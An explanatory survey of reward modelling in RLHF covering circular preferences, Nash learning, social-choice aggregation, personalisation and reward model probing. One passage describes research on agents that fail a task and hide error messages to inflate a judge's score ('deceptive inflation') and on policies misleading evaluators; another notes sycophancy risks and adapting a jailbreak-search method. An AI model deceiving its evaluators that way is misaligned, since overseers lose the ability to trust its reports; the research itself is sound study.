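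In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) developed a statistical test of whether any set of scores fits a set of comparisons. They point out that the fit can be poor even when preferences are transitive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order is clear, but under the Bradley-Terry model the first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time. The best-fitting scores predict 57% for each of the first two pairs and 63% for the third, so they are wrong about all three.

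People who face the same choice repeatedly often choose differently, according to the psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober quote. In the study of motives, 11% of participants were consistent within each set of three but changed their order from one set to the next. Random changes like these only add noise, but a steady drift is worse because the fitted score then averages an old taste with a new one. Lambert thinks preferences drift both during labelling and afterwards, but outsiders lack the dated labels to measure it.

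### Do people have circular preferences?

Tversky reported in 1969 that some people made circular choices between specially designed gambles, and psychologists have argued about it ever since. A person who changes their mind can look intransitive without ever being so. For example, a reader might have three equally common moods, ranking three poems A, B, C in the first, B, C, A in the second, and C, A, B in the third. Over many days they will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, even though their ranking is consistent on any given day.

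Regenwetter and colleagues allowed for such mixtures in *Transitivity of preferences* and found that data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people whose majority choices formed cycles. The two results are compatible, since the reader with three moods would fit both. Some economists have since used response times to argue that some of the violations are real.

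Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, are uncommon with more ordinary questions. When people compared motives, 8% of the sets of three were intransitive. The average was 2.6% when they compared ages, heights and weights, where any violation must be a mistake. Random answers would have produced about 52%. *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* reports an average violation rate of 4% among 94 students who could declare a tie, and about 60% of them had no violations.

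Language models also produce circular preferences, which matters because these models now do much of the labelling. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's choices mix several consistent orders, much like the three moods. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), removing the circles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, so most of the circles were probably noise.

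### Scoring pairs instead of responses

But suppose the circles are real, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score. With equal scores, the reward model predicts 50% for every pair. A beats B 10 percentage points more often than predicted, which pushes A's score up, but beats C 10 points less often than predicted, which pushes it down by the same amount. The same is true for B and C, so the scores stay equal, and the reward doesn't push a policy trained on it towards any of the three.

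The problem barely affects the loss, which is 0.693 per comparison, compared with 0.673 for a model that predicted the true probabilities. The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collected. If nobody compared C with A, the reward model would score A 0.4 points above B and B 0.4 points above C, and would predict that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaced the single score with a short list of numbers for each response. In the simplest version there are two numbers, which one can picture as an arrow on a flat surface. The log-odds that A beats B are

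s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, as it should. For arrows of equal length, s is proportional to the sine of the angle from A to B. Three such arrows spaced 120 degrees apart therefore reproduce the circle exactly, because each is the same angle ahead of the next. If the second number is the same for every response, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, so the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

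Earlier models could also represent circular preferences, by processing both responses together. But to compare 32 responses with one another, they have to process 496 pairs, while Zhang and colleagues' general preference model processes each response once.

Two numbers per response are not always enough. A fourth poem that beats the other three would need all of their arrows to lie within the half-turn ahead of its own, which is impossible when the three arrows are spread around the whole circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an ordinary score difference to the arrow formula. A response that is simply better can get a high score, and the arrows represent any circular preferences that remain. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) proposes a similar split for comparisons in general, including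 sports results.

| Accuracy, best version of each model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of artificial circles, 2 billion parameters | 50–63% | 100% | – |
| RewardBench, 2 billion | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

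The first row shows that the method can represent circular preferences, but Zhang and colleagues had to construct them, for example by judging some pairs of responses on honesty and others on helpfulness. The other rows cannot show any benefit from modelling circular preferences, because the main RewardBench pairs and the RewardBench 2 items compare right responses with wrong ones. Something else about the more flexible model must have raised those scores.

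The improvements are also small at 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues stress that their hybrid did best in the ties domain, but it beat the Bradley-Terry model there by one prompt out of 102. A variant that omits a component they recommend scored 71.3% overall, slightly higher than their best complete model.

Results for the trained policies are similar. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare policies trained with their preference model and with a Bradley-Terry model at twelve points in training. Their policies had a higher raw win rate every time, but a lower length-corrected win rate in ten of the twelve comparisons. In one case, their policy's responses were 65% longer than those of the Bradley-Terry policy. Huang and colleagues obtained better length-corrected results, and on Arena-Hard their policy won 46.8% of the time, compared with 40.9% for the Bradley-Terry baseline.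 However, they had changed the training algorithm as well as the preference model.

### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

With pair scores there may be no best response to aim for. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, suggest looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

π* = the policy π that maximises the lowest value of P(π preferred to π′) over all rival policies π′

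This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response and the preferred one wins. In the 60% circle, a policy that always writes A loses to one that always writes C. A policy that writes each poem a third of the time wins half its contests against any rival, so it is the equilibrium.

The two objectives produce different policies if A's win rate against B rises to 61%. A then scores very slightly higher than the others, and without a KL penalty, a policy trained on the scores would always write A and lose to C 60% of the time. The Nash policy changes only slightly, to about 35% for C and 32% each for A and B.

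To approximate this solution, Munos and colleagues train a preference model that reads two responses and gives the probability that a person would prefer the first. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes a response.
2. An opponent, which blends the current policy with the starting one, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins.
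4. The algorithm makes that response more likely if the probability is above 50% and less likely if it is below, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

A policy that plays only against itself may circle the equilibrium without settling. Munos and colleagues prove that the policy itself converges when it plays against the blended opponent, at least when every response has its own adjustable probability.

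Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. Their best policy beat an ordinary RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the starting model beat that model 94% of the time but beat the RLHF policy only 15% of the time, so the choice of training opponent matters a great deal. They don't claim that their method is better than RLHF, because the two approaches used different models of preference and they had not tuned the settings for each.

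The Nash objective has drawbacks of its own. Each training step needs two responses, and a user who repeats a prompt may get a different kind of answer each time. It also doesn't protect minorities as well as the example suggests. If one response beats every other by 51% to 49%, the Nash policy without a KL penalty always produces that response.

Nobody has shown that real preference data contain enough circles, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, to justify the extra work of scoring pairs. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't contain any, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists. Circles may also arise from pooling different people's labels. In simulations with three responses, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025)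 found them in about 6% of random mixtures of people whose individual preferences were consistent. For one person's judgement, uneven noise is probably a bigger problem than circles. Pair scores may help with noise too, but testing this directly would require many comparisons of the same few responses.

### Judging a process, and judging it from outside

When people compare clips of behaviour instead of finished answers, the usual model assumes their preferences depend on the total reward in each clip. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people judge by regret instead, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Suppose an agent in a game loses one point per step and starts four steps from the goal. In one clip it takes three steps towards the goal, and in another it takes three steps and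 ends up where it began. The agent loses three points in both clips, so total reward predicts an even split. Regret is zero in the first clip and three in the second, so it predicts a preference for the first, which most people would share.

Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, the regret model can recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour, and that the summed-reward model sometimes can't. Regret also predicted people's choices better in a simple delivery game. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two models are equivalent, because regret is then the best possible score minus the actual one, and the best possible score cancels out when two answers are compared. The difference matters for agents that work through many steps, where a labeller may see only part of the job. But regret is harder to calculate, because it requires knowing the best possible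 behaviour.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider judges who can't see everything that happened. Suppose an agent installs a program and the judge reads only the log. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. A clean log has meant success 80% of the time, so the judge values a clean log at 0.8. An agent that fails and hides the error messages then earns 0.8 instead of 0. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

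Lang and colleagues call the opposite problem overjustification. An agent that has succeeded could add a long report to prove it. The wasted effort lowers the work's real value from 1 to 0.9, but the report raises the judge's estimate from 0.8 to 0.9. Wen and colleagues' policies misled evaluators who could see the whole response but had too little time to check it, which has much the same effect as seeing only part of it. If developers know what the judge could see and what the judge believed about the rest, they can sometimes infer the true reward. Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases no amount of feedback is enough.

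### Asking for more than a choice

Some of what a binary choice leaves out is easy to collect. If labellers can declare a tie, the Bradley-Terry model needs only one more parameter, a threshold t that the score gap has to overcome:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − (r_A − r_B)))

With t = 0.5 and equal scores, the model predicts 38% for each response and 24% for a tie. Graded answers can be used to set a margin in the loss, so that a response labellers called much better has to score well above the other. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models this way. But one labeller may call a response "much better" when another would call it "slightly better".

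Lambert lists other kinds of feedback, including thumbs up or down on a single response, labels on particular words, and written criticism. In a written comment, a rater can explain that a poem is good except for its last line, which they can't do with a single score. But these richer kinds are harder to collect, and he says developers don't often use them extensively.

A reward model also estimates the probability that people will prefer one response to another, and accuracy doesn't measure whether these probabilities are right. The model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, people choose the favoured response as often as it predicts. For example, they should choose that response in 73% of the pairs for which the model predicts 73%. Doubling all the scores leaves the accuracy unchanged but turns a prediction of 73% into 88%. In training, doubling the scores has the same effect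 as halving β, the weight of the KL penalty. Tuning β can therefore correct for overconfidence that is the same everywhere, but not for a reward model that is overconfident about poems and underconfident about code.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured calibration on RewardBench 2. They converted the scores of the four responses to each prompt into the probability that each was the best, grouped the predictions by confidence, and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, if 60 predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and 40 have 60% confidence and 65% accuracy, the average gap is 8 percentage points.

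Thies and colleagues found that reward models with higher benchmark scores were usually better calibrated. The link was strongest in the focus and safety domains and weakest in mathematics and precise instructions. Each test item has one right response, so the test measures whether a reward model's confidence matches how often it is correct. It does not measure whether a prediction of 60% means that 60% of people would agree. The study left out the ties domain and leaves open whether better calibration trains better policies.

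### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to model, so better formulas for preferences will not satisfy them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences come from people's values, norms and reasons but don't contain them. Suppose someone asks whether their poem is good enough to read at a funeral tomorrow. A labeller may prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one because the poem is fine, because the writer is grieving, or because it is too late to change anything. The preference pair is the same in each case, but the reasons lead to different answers for the next person who asks about a poem. A single score also implies that a certain amount of kindness makes up for a given amount of dishonesty, and people may not weigh the two that way.

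Lambert mentions two older versions of this worry. The economist Amartya Sen argued that what people choose is not always what they prefer, and Albert Hirschman argued that people have preferences about their own preferences. A user might click on the flattering answer while wishing they preferred the honest one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards. They deny that a rational agent must maximise expected utility, so in their view even a perfect utility function would be the wrong goal.

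A defender of reward models can accept most of this criticism. A ranking can be useful without describing the values of the person who made it, as when a judge ranks cakes in a baking contest. InstructGPT's labellers followed pages of instructions about what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless, so their labels partly reflected how well a response met a standard, not just what they liked. On this reading, RLHF already does a rough version of what the critics want. Any written standard would also need a person or model to decide which of two responses meets it better.

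This defence works best when the reward model ranks responses similar to those labellers have seen and the training is mild. It is weaker when a policy optimises the score hard or faces situations the labellers never considered, because the reasons behind the labels then matter more than the labels themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they trained no models. Researchers could test it by training one policy on plain preferences and another on an explicit standard for its role, then comparing them on cases where two values conflict in a way neither training set covered.

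## Whose preferences should count when people disagree?

A reward model learns from many people's labels, but developers usually leave out who gave each label, so a difference of opinion looks the same as a labelling error. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, 60% of raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B. But if each rater picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.4 points higher. After training on these scores with a KL weight of 0.1, a policy that started out writing both responses equally often would write A 98% of the time.

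Raters' mistakes can help comparison data reflect how strongly people feel, because people make more mistakes when they hardly care. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer A and the other 40% always choose B. A then wins most comparisons only if the 60% choose it more than five times out of six.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic case. A company uses ratings from its customers to train a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of the customers come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most users get slightly better answers, but the few who need the grant may never hear of it. Income here is an example of hidden context, the researchers' term for anything that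 affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input.

### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response. The result holds because minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. If the two differed, changing the response's score would lower the loss. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank responses by their actual averages. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread equally across all pairs, and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

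Suppose 51% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

A wins every pairwise vote, but the fitted model gives B the highest score, about 0.7 points above A. The model predicts that B beats A 67% of the time, but the true figure is 49%.

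That may be a good outcome, since everyone ranks B first or second, while nearly half the raters put A last. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses, and its critics object that it therefore favours bland ones. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This step looks like data cleaning, but it can decide which group of raters gets its way, and in this example it would make A the winner.

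B's victory also depends on C, which nobody prefers to B. Without C, A wins with 51%. Adding nine rewordings of C to the dataset raises B's average win rate to 95%, although nobody's preferences have changed. This matters in practice because language models often give the same answer in many wordings, and how many of them end up in the data depends largely on chance in sampling. Halpern and colleagues describe a corrected loss that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. The correction works only as well as the developer's measure of how similar two answers are.

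Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 51% claim to rank the responses A, C, B, the averages become 51% for A, 50% for C and 49% for B, so their favourite, A, wins. They would need some idea of how the others vote, which an organised group could easily have.

### Giving each response a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In the simpler version, it learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance of preferring A to B is

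P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the response. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves account for. The lower it is, the more hidden context there is.

They tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, where raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 when they pooled the two sets without labeling which was which. A second version of the method, which spreads each response's probability over a set of fixed score levels, showed the same drop.

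The researchers also collected prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. The second version of the new method did so 32% of the time when it used the average score, and 13% of the time when it used a very pessimistic score, the 1st percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

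In this test, however, the hidden context was which instructions the raters had received, and the researchers could check the answer because they knew which half each pair came from. When raters hold different values, a wide spread shows that they disagree but not whose side to take. Using the pessimistic score resolves the disagreement by avoiding whatever some raters might strongly dislike, which suits dangerous requests better than satire.

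Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters always pick the response they value more, no algorithm can reliably rank responses by average value from these comparisons, even with unlimited data. A 60:40 split looks the same whether the 40% care a great deal or hardly at all. However, if hidden differences act like random noise of the same size on every response, Borda count and average value give the same ranking.

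### What voting theory can settle

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, is much older than RLHF. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use it. In their example, 23 voters rank three options: 4 voters rank them A > B > C, 4 rank them A > C > B, 9 rank them B > C > A, 4 rank them C > A > B, and 2 rank them C > B > A.

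Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, so the method drops the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins. The same votes can therefore elect any of the three options, depending on the rule. A reward model fitted to these votes in the usual way would favour C.

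No rule avoids every objection. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule for combining rankings can't meet all of the following conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the individuals' rankings are.
- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It ranks A against B using only people's preferences between those two.
- It doesn't let one person dictate the result.

Most of the usual rules violate the third condition. Under Borda count, for example, adding C can change whether A or B ranks higher. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it, but they don't recommend one rule for every case.

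A weaker demand is that a reward model should respect unanimity. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that it may fail even this. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the model can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, it must choose that ranking. When each response's score can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry model meets the first condition but can fail the second, as it does when 51% of raters prefer A to both B and C.

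Real reward models can't set the score of each response independently, because they must also score text they have never seen. Ge and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that each rater's preferences also follow such a sum, and that every rater supplies a complete ranking. Under these assumptions, the Bradley-Terry model and a wide class of similar methods fail both conditions in some cases.

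The counterexample has two features and six responses: three very different ones and a near-copy of each. The model has to put a positive weight on the first feature to fit the many comparisons between the very different responses. Everyone prefers the near-copy of the third response to the original, but the near-copy has slightly less of the first feature, so the model gives it a lower score. The model ranks this pair wrongly because one unanimous preference between two similar responses has too little effect on the overall fit.

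The wrongly ranked responses have almost equal scores, so the damage in this example would be small, and the theorem doesn't show how common such errors are. In practice, developers tend to train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both conditions. It ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, as far as the features allow, and never reverses a unanimous preference. They stress that their results are theoretical and don't claim that the rule would train a better policy.

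### How much value can pooling lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much value can be lost by learning from choices alone. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users might get half the average value that was possible.

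They assume that users value each response between 0 and 1 and that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap in value is multiplied by a number η that sets how sharply choices depend on value. At η = 5, a user who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A 99% of the time, and a user whose values differ by 0.1 picks the response they value more 62% of the time. With such raters, the 60:40 example turns out well, because A wins only 38% of the comparisons. They also analyze one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to set the probability of each response.

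Even so, if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 2.5 at η = 5. To see why, suppose 9% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special one at 0 and all others at 0.04. The special response has an average value of about 0.09, and every other response about 0.036. But each response beats each other response almost exactly half the time. The 9% can't choose their favourite more than 100% of the time, however much they care, so the comparisons give no clue to which response is special. If there are many responses, a method that guesses will almost always miss it.

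Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this lowest possible distortion. RLHF without a KL limit has higher distortion, which grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². Arena ratings come from the same kind of fit, so the same analysis applies to them, and the top-rated model may be considerably less useful on average than one rated below it.

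When KL divergence from the starting policy is limited, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. The proof uses a mismatch between the data and the policy. Raters mostly compare responses A and B with a third response, C, which the starting policy almost never produces. A tiny minority loves B, which gives B a slightly better record against C than A has, although A has the higher average value. The KL limit keeps the policy from switching to C, so RLHF favors B over A. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the starting policy, which is closer to recommended practice.

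These are worst cases, and the theorems don't show how often real groups of users resemble them. Average value isn't the only sensible goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

They also describe a fairly simple way to get more information, which is to ask each rater for two comparisons. With only one each, a population of indifferent people looks the same as one split into two passionate camps, since both give a 50:50 result. With two, a passionate rater's answers will tend to be correlated. If people's preferences meet certain conditions, two comparisons each are enough to work out how many people hold which preferences. The time a rater takes to decide may also reveal how much they care. To use either signal, a developer has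 to record which labels came from the same person.

### What raters disagree about

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) uses anonymous identifiers to link each rating to a profile of the participant who gave it. The 1,500 participants first filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted language models to behave. They all spoke English but came from many countries, and they include two samples that match the census, one for the United Kingdom and one for the United States. The dataset concentrates on prompts about values and on controversies between cultures, where people are likely to disagree. This makes it well suited to studying conflict, but researchers can't use it to estimate how often people disagree about ordinary requests.

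A larger and more varied group of raters doesn't help if the responses they compare are all alike. If both responses to a question about caring for elderly parents recommend putting one's own career first, a rater who puts family first can't express that preference by choosing between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduces the Community Alignment dataset (2025), presents experiments to show that existing collection methods cannot teach a model certain preferences. The dataset's creators chose their collection strategy with this problem in mind.

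Much disagreement between raters has little to do with deep values. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classifies the causes, using 100 randomly chosen examples of disagreement from each of two datasets. Raters disagreed about how long a response should be, how to lay it out and what kind of user it should suit. On some requests, the preference was a matter of taste. Raters also disagreed about whether the model should have refused, and about which of two refusals was better.

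These causes need different treatment. The reward model could learn an average length that suits nobody in particular, but a user who wants short answers can ask for them. The Pell Grant case is similar, since the chatbot could ask whether money is a concern. A disagreement over refusing a dangerous request is harder, because the answer affects people other than the user.

### One model, several, or one for each user

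A developer who knows that raters disagree has several options. In the example with the 60:40 split, they would have these results:

| Approach | What users get | Average value | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score, from pooled choices | A | 0.60 | Which response wins more often |
| One score, from average value | B | 0.94 | How much each response is worth to each rater |
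| Maximin over the two groups | B | 0.94 | Who is in which group, and both groups' values on a common scale |
| Two models, picked at random 60:40 | A or B | 0.74 | How the raters divide |
| A personalised model, or a choice of models | Their favourite | 1.00 | What each user prefers, unless the user chooses |

Most of the possible gain here comes from choosing a better single response, and personalisation adds only 0.06. But if the groups were the same size and each found the other's favourite worthless, no single response could do better than 0.5, while personalisation would still reach 1.

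Chakraborty and colleagues, cited by Gölz and colleagues, argue that RLHF may follow the majority and ignore a minority. Maximin addresses this by choosing the policy that is best for the worst-off group. It can favor a small gain for a few users over a larger gain for almost everyone. If 99% of users value A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the other 1% value A at 0.4 and B at 0.5, maximin chooses B. Maximin also requires the developer to set a zero point for each group before deciding which is worst off, and this has to be done by some other means because preference comparisons reveal only the gaps between a group's scores.

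Grouping raters by demographics or by how they vote is another choice the developer has to make. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that avoids grouping by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the raters' choices. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. The developer can train a policy on each reward model and then let users choose a policy, show several answers side by side, combine them in a consensus statement, or pick a policy at random. Picking at random scores poorly in the table, but users still sometimes see answers that a minority prefers, which may be useful for creative work.

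Personalised reward models give each user their own reward function. No single user gives enough ratings to train a separate model, so these methods assume that each person's tastes are a mixture of a few common ones. They estimate a user's mixture from a handful of choices and use it to adjust a shared model.

### How well do personalised reward models work?

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a test from 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points that the particular user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human annotators gave the chosen responses about 4.9 out of 5 on the user's points and the rejected ones about 1.5. Selected results, in percent correct, were:

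| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| VPL (personalised) | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| GPO (personalised) | 58.8 | 66.5 | 67.6 |
| SynthesizeMe (personalised) | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| PAL (personalised) | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, fine-tuned for comparison | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |

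The general reward models in the first three rows were given no information about the user, so their success can't come from personalisation. Ma and colleagues suggest that users' wishes partly overlap with what most people want. The responses also differed somewhat in general quality. Annotators rated the chosen ones at about 4.9 for helpfulness and the rejected ones at 4.3 to 4.6, although the paper describes them as equivalent apart from the user's criteria. Gemini, the best performer, had also written the responses.

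The personalised methods mostly did worse than the general ones, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Some are meant to learn from several questions per user, and the researchers had to adapt them because this dataset has only one. VPL and GPO still beat the fine-tuned Bradley-Terry model by 6 to 10 points on lifestyle and society, though not on the arts.

General reward models became less accurate when given the user's history. They improved when another model first turned that history into a list of what the user probably wanted, and were often more accurate than with no history. Presumably a reward model trained on prompts and responses can apply a stated criterion more easily than it can infer one from the user's old questions.

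Ma and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts downstream performance by using several reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a very small policy of half a billion parameters. An LLM judge with access to each user's criteria graded the results. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of the reward models and their downstream ranking was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These correlations are higher than those for two earlier personalised tests (0.14 at most), but too weak to support the paper's description of its benchmark as a robust proxy. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of just six reward models, and with so few, any correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be chance.

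### How far should personalisation go?

The case for personalisation is strongest where a choice affects only the user. If one person wants a two-line answer and another wants the full derivation, or if they like different kinds of poems, there is no reason to let a majority of strangers decide. Personalisation may also serve small groups whose preferences a pooled reward would not reflect, such as the students who need a grant.

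But a user's ratings reflect more than such tastes. Suppose someone marks down long answers and also any answer that questions their diet. A personalised reward model would learn both preferences, and the labels don't show that one concerns style and the other accuracy. Training on the second would encourage sycophancy tailored to that user. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold, and they cite calls to limit it. They don't measure the size of this effect. The researchers who built the Community Alignment dataset also don't recommend steering a model towards any and all preferences. They see the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step.

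One way to limit personalisation is to apply it only to length, format and tone, and keep a shared standard for accuracy and for requests that could harm others. Individual ratings are a poor way to set that standard, because the people at risk from a harmful answer are often not the ones rating it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest using methods developed for citizens' assemblies to select a representative group from everyone the system affects.

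## What does a trained reward model actually reward?

A reward model may learn something unintended from its labels, whoever supplies them. Benchmarks often miss this. Some researchers look for it in the model's internal activations, but they can also learn a good deal from just its scores or the preference data used to train it.

### Every possible one-word answer

Nobody can score every possible response to a prompt, but it is possible to score every response that is one token long. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and scraps of code. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, which it calls exhaustive token search, on ten open reward models, nine of which were in RewardBench's top twenty at the time. It scores every token as a complete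 answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and examines the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens for each model.

Two reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crime, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training had more influence on the Gemma-based model and helpfulness training had more influence on the Llama-based one.

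They then compared all ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The average rank correlations imply that two reward models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and that a reward model agreed with the visitors about 65% of the time. Five of the reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The visitors aren't a representative sample, and the site asks them which item they "rank higher", which is not quite the question the reward models were given, so the disagreement between reward models is better evidence of a problem than their disagreement with people.

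Some of the largest gaps concerned identity groups. "Black people" came about 200th in the visitors' ranking, but its average rank among the reward models was 6,591. "Homosexuals" was among the Llama-based model's lowest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues think that such words appear mostly in harmful, rejected responses in the training data, so the reward model learns to give the words themselves low scores. They didn't test this explanation, but one of their results fits it. In a search of two- and three-token answers with the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". If the model had learned to reward hostility towards the group, it would presumably have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. Avoidance can still do harm, for instance if a policy learns to omit a group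 from answers where it belongs.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. Many tokens scored low for both the "best" and "worst" prompts, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored high for both, so the reward models did not treat the prompts as simple opposites. The models drew finer distinctions among positive words with the "best" prompt and, on average, among negative words with the "worst" prompt, though only five of the ten models showed the latter pattern. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking labellers only which response is better, and never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses.

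### From one word to a whole answer

Gemma's vocabulary allows about 17 quadrillion three-token answers, so the researchers had to search selectively for longer answers. They adapted greedy coordinate gradient, a method designed to find prompts that break a model's safety training. Their version starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the reward model's score.

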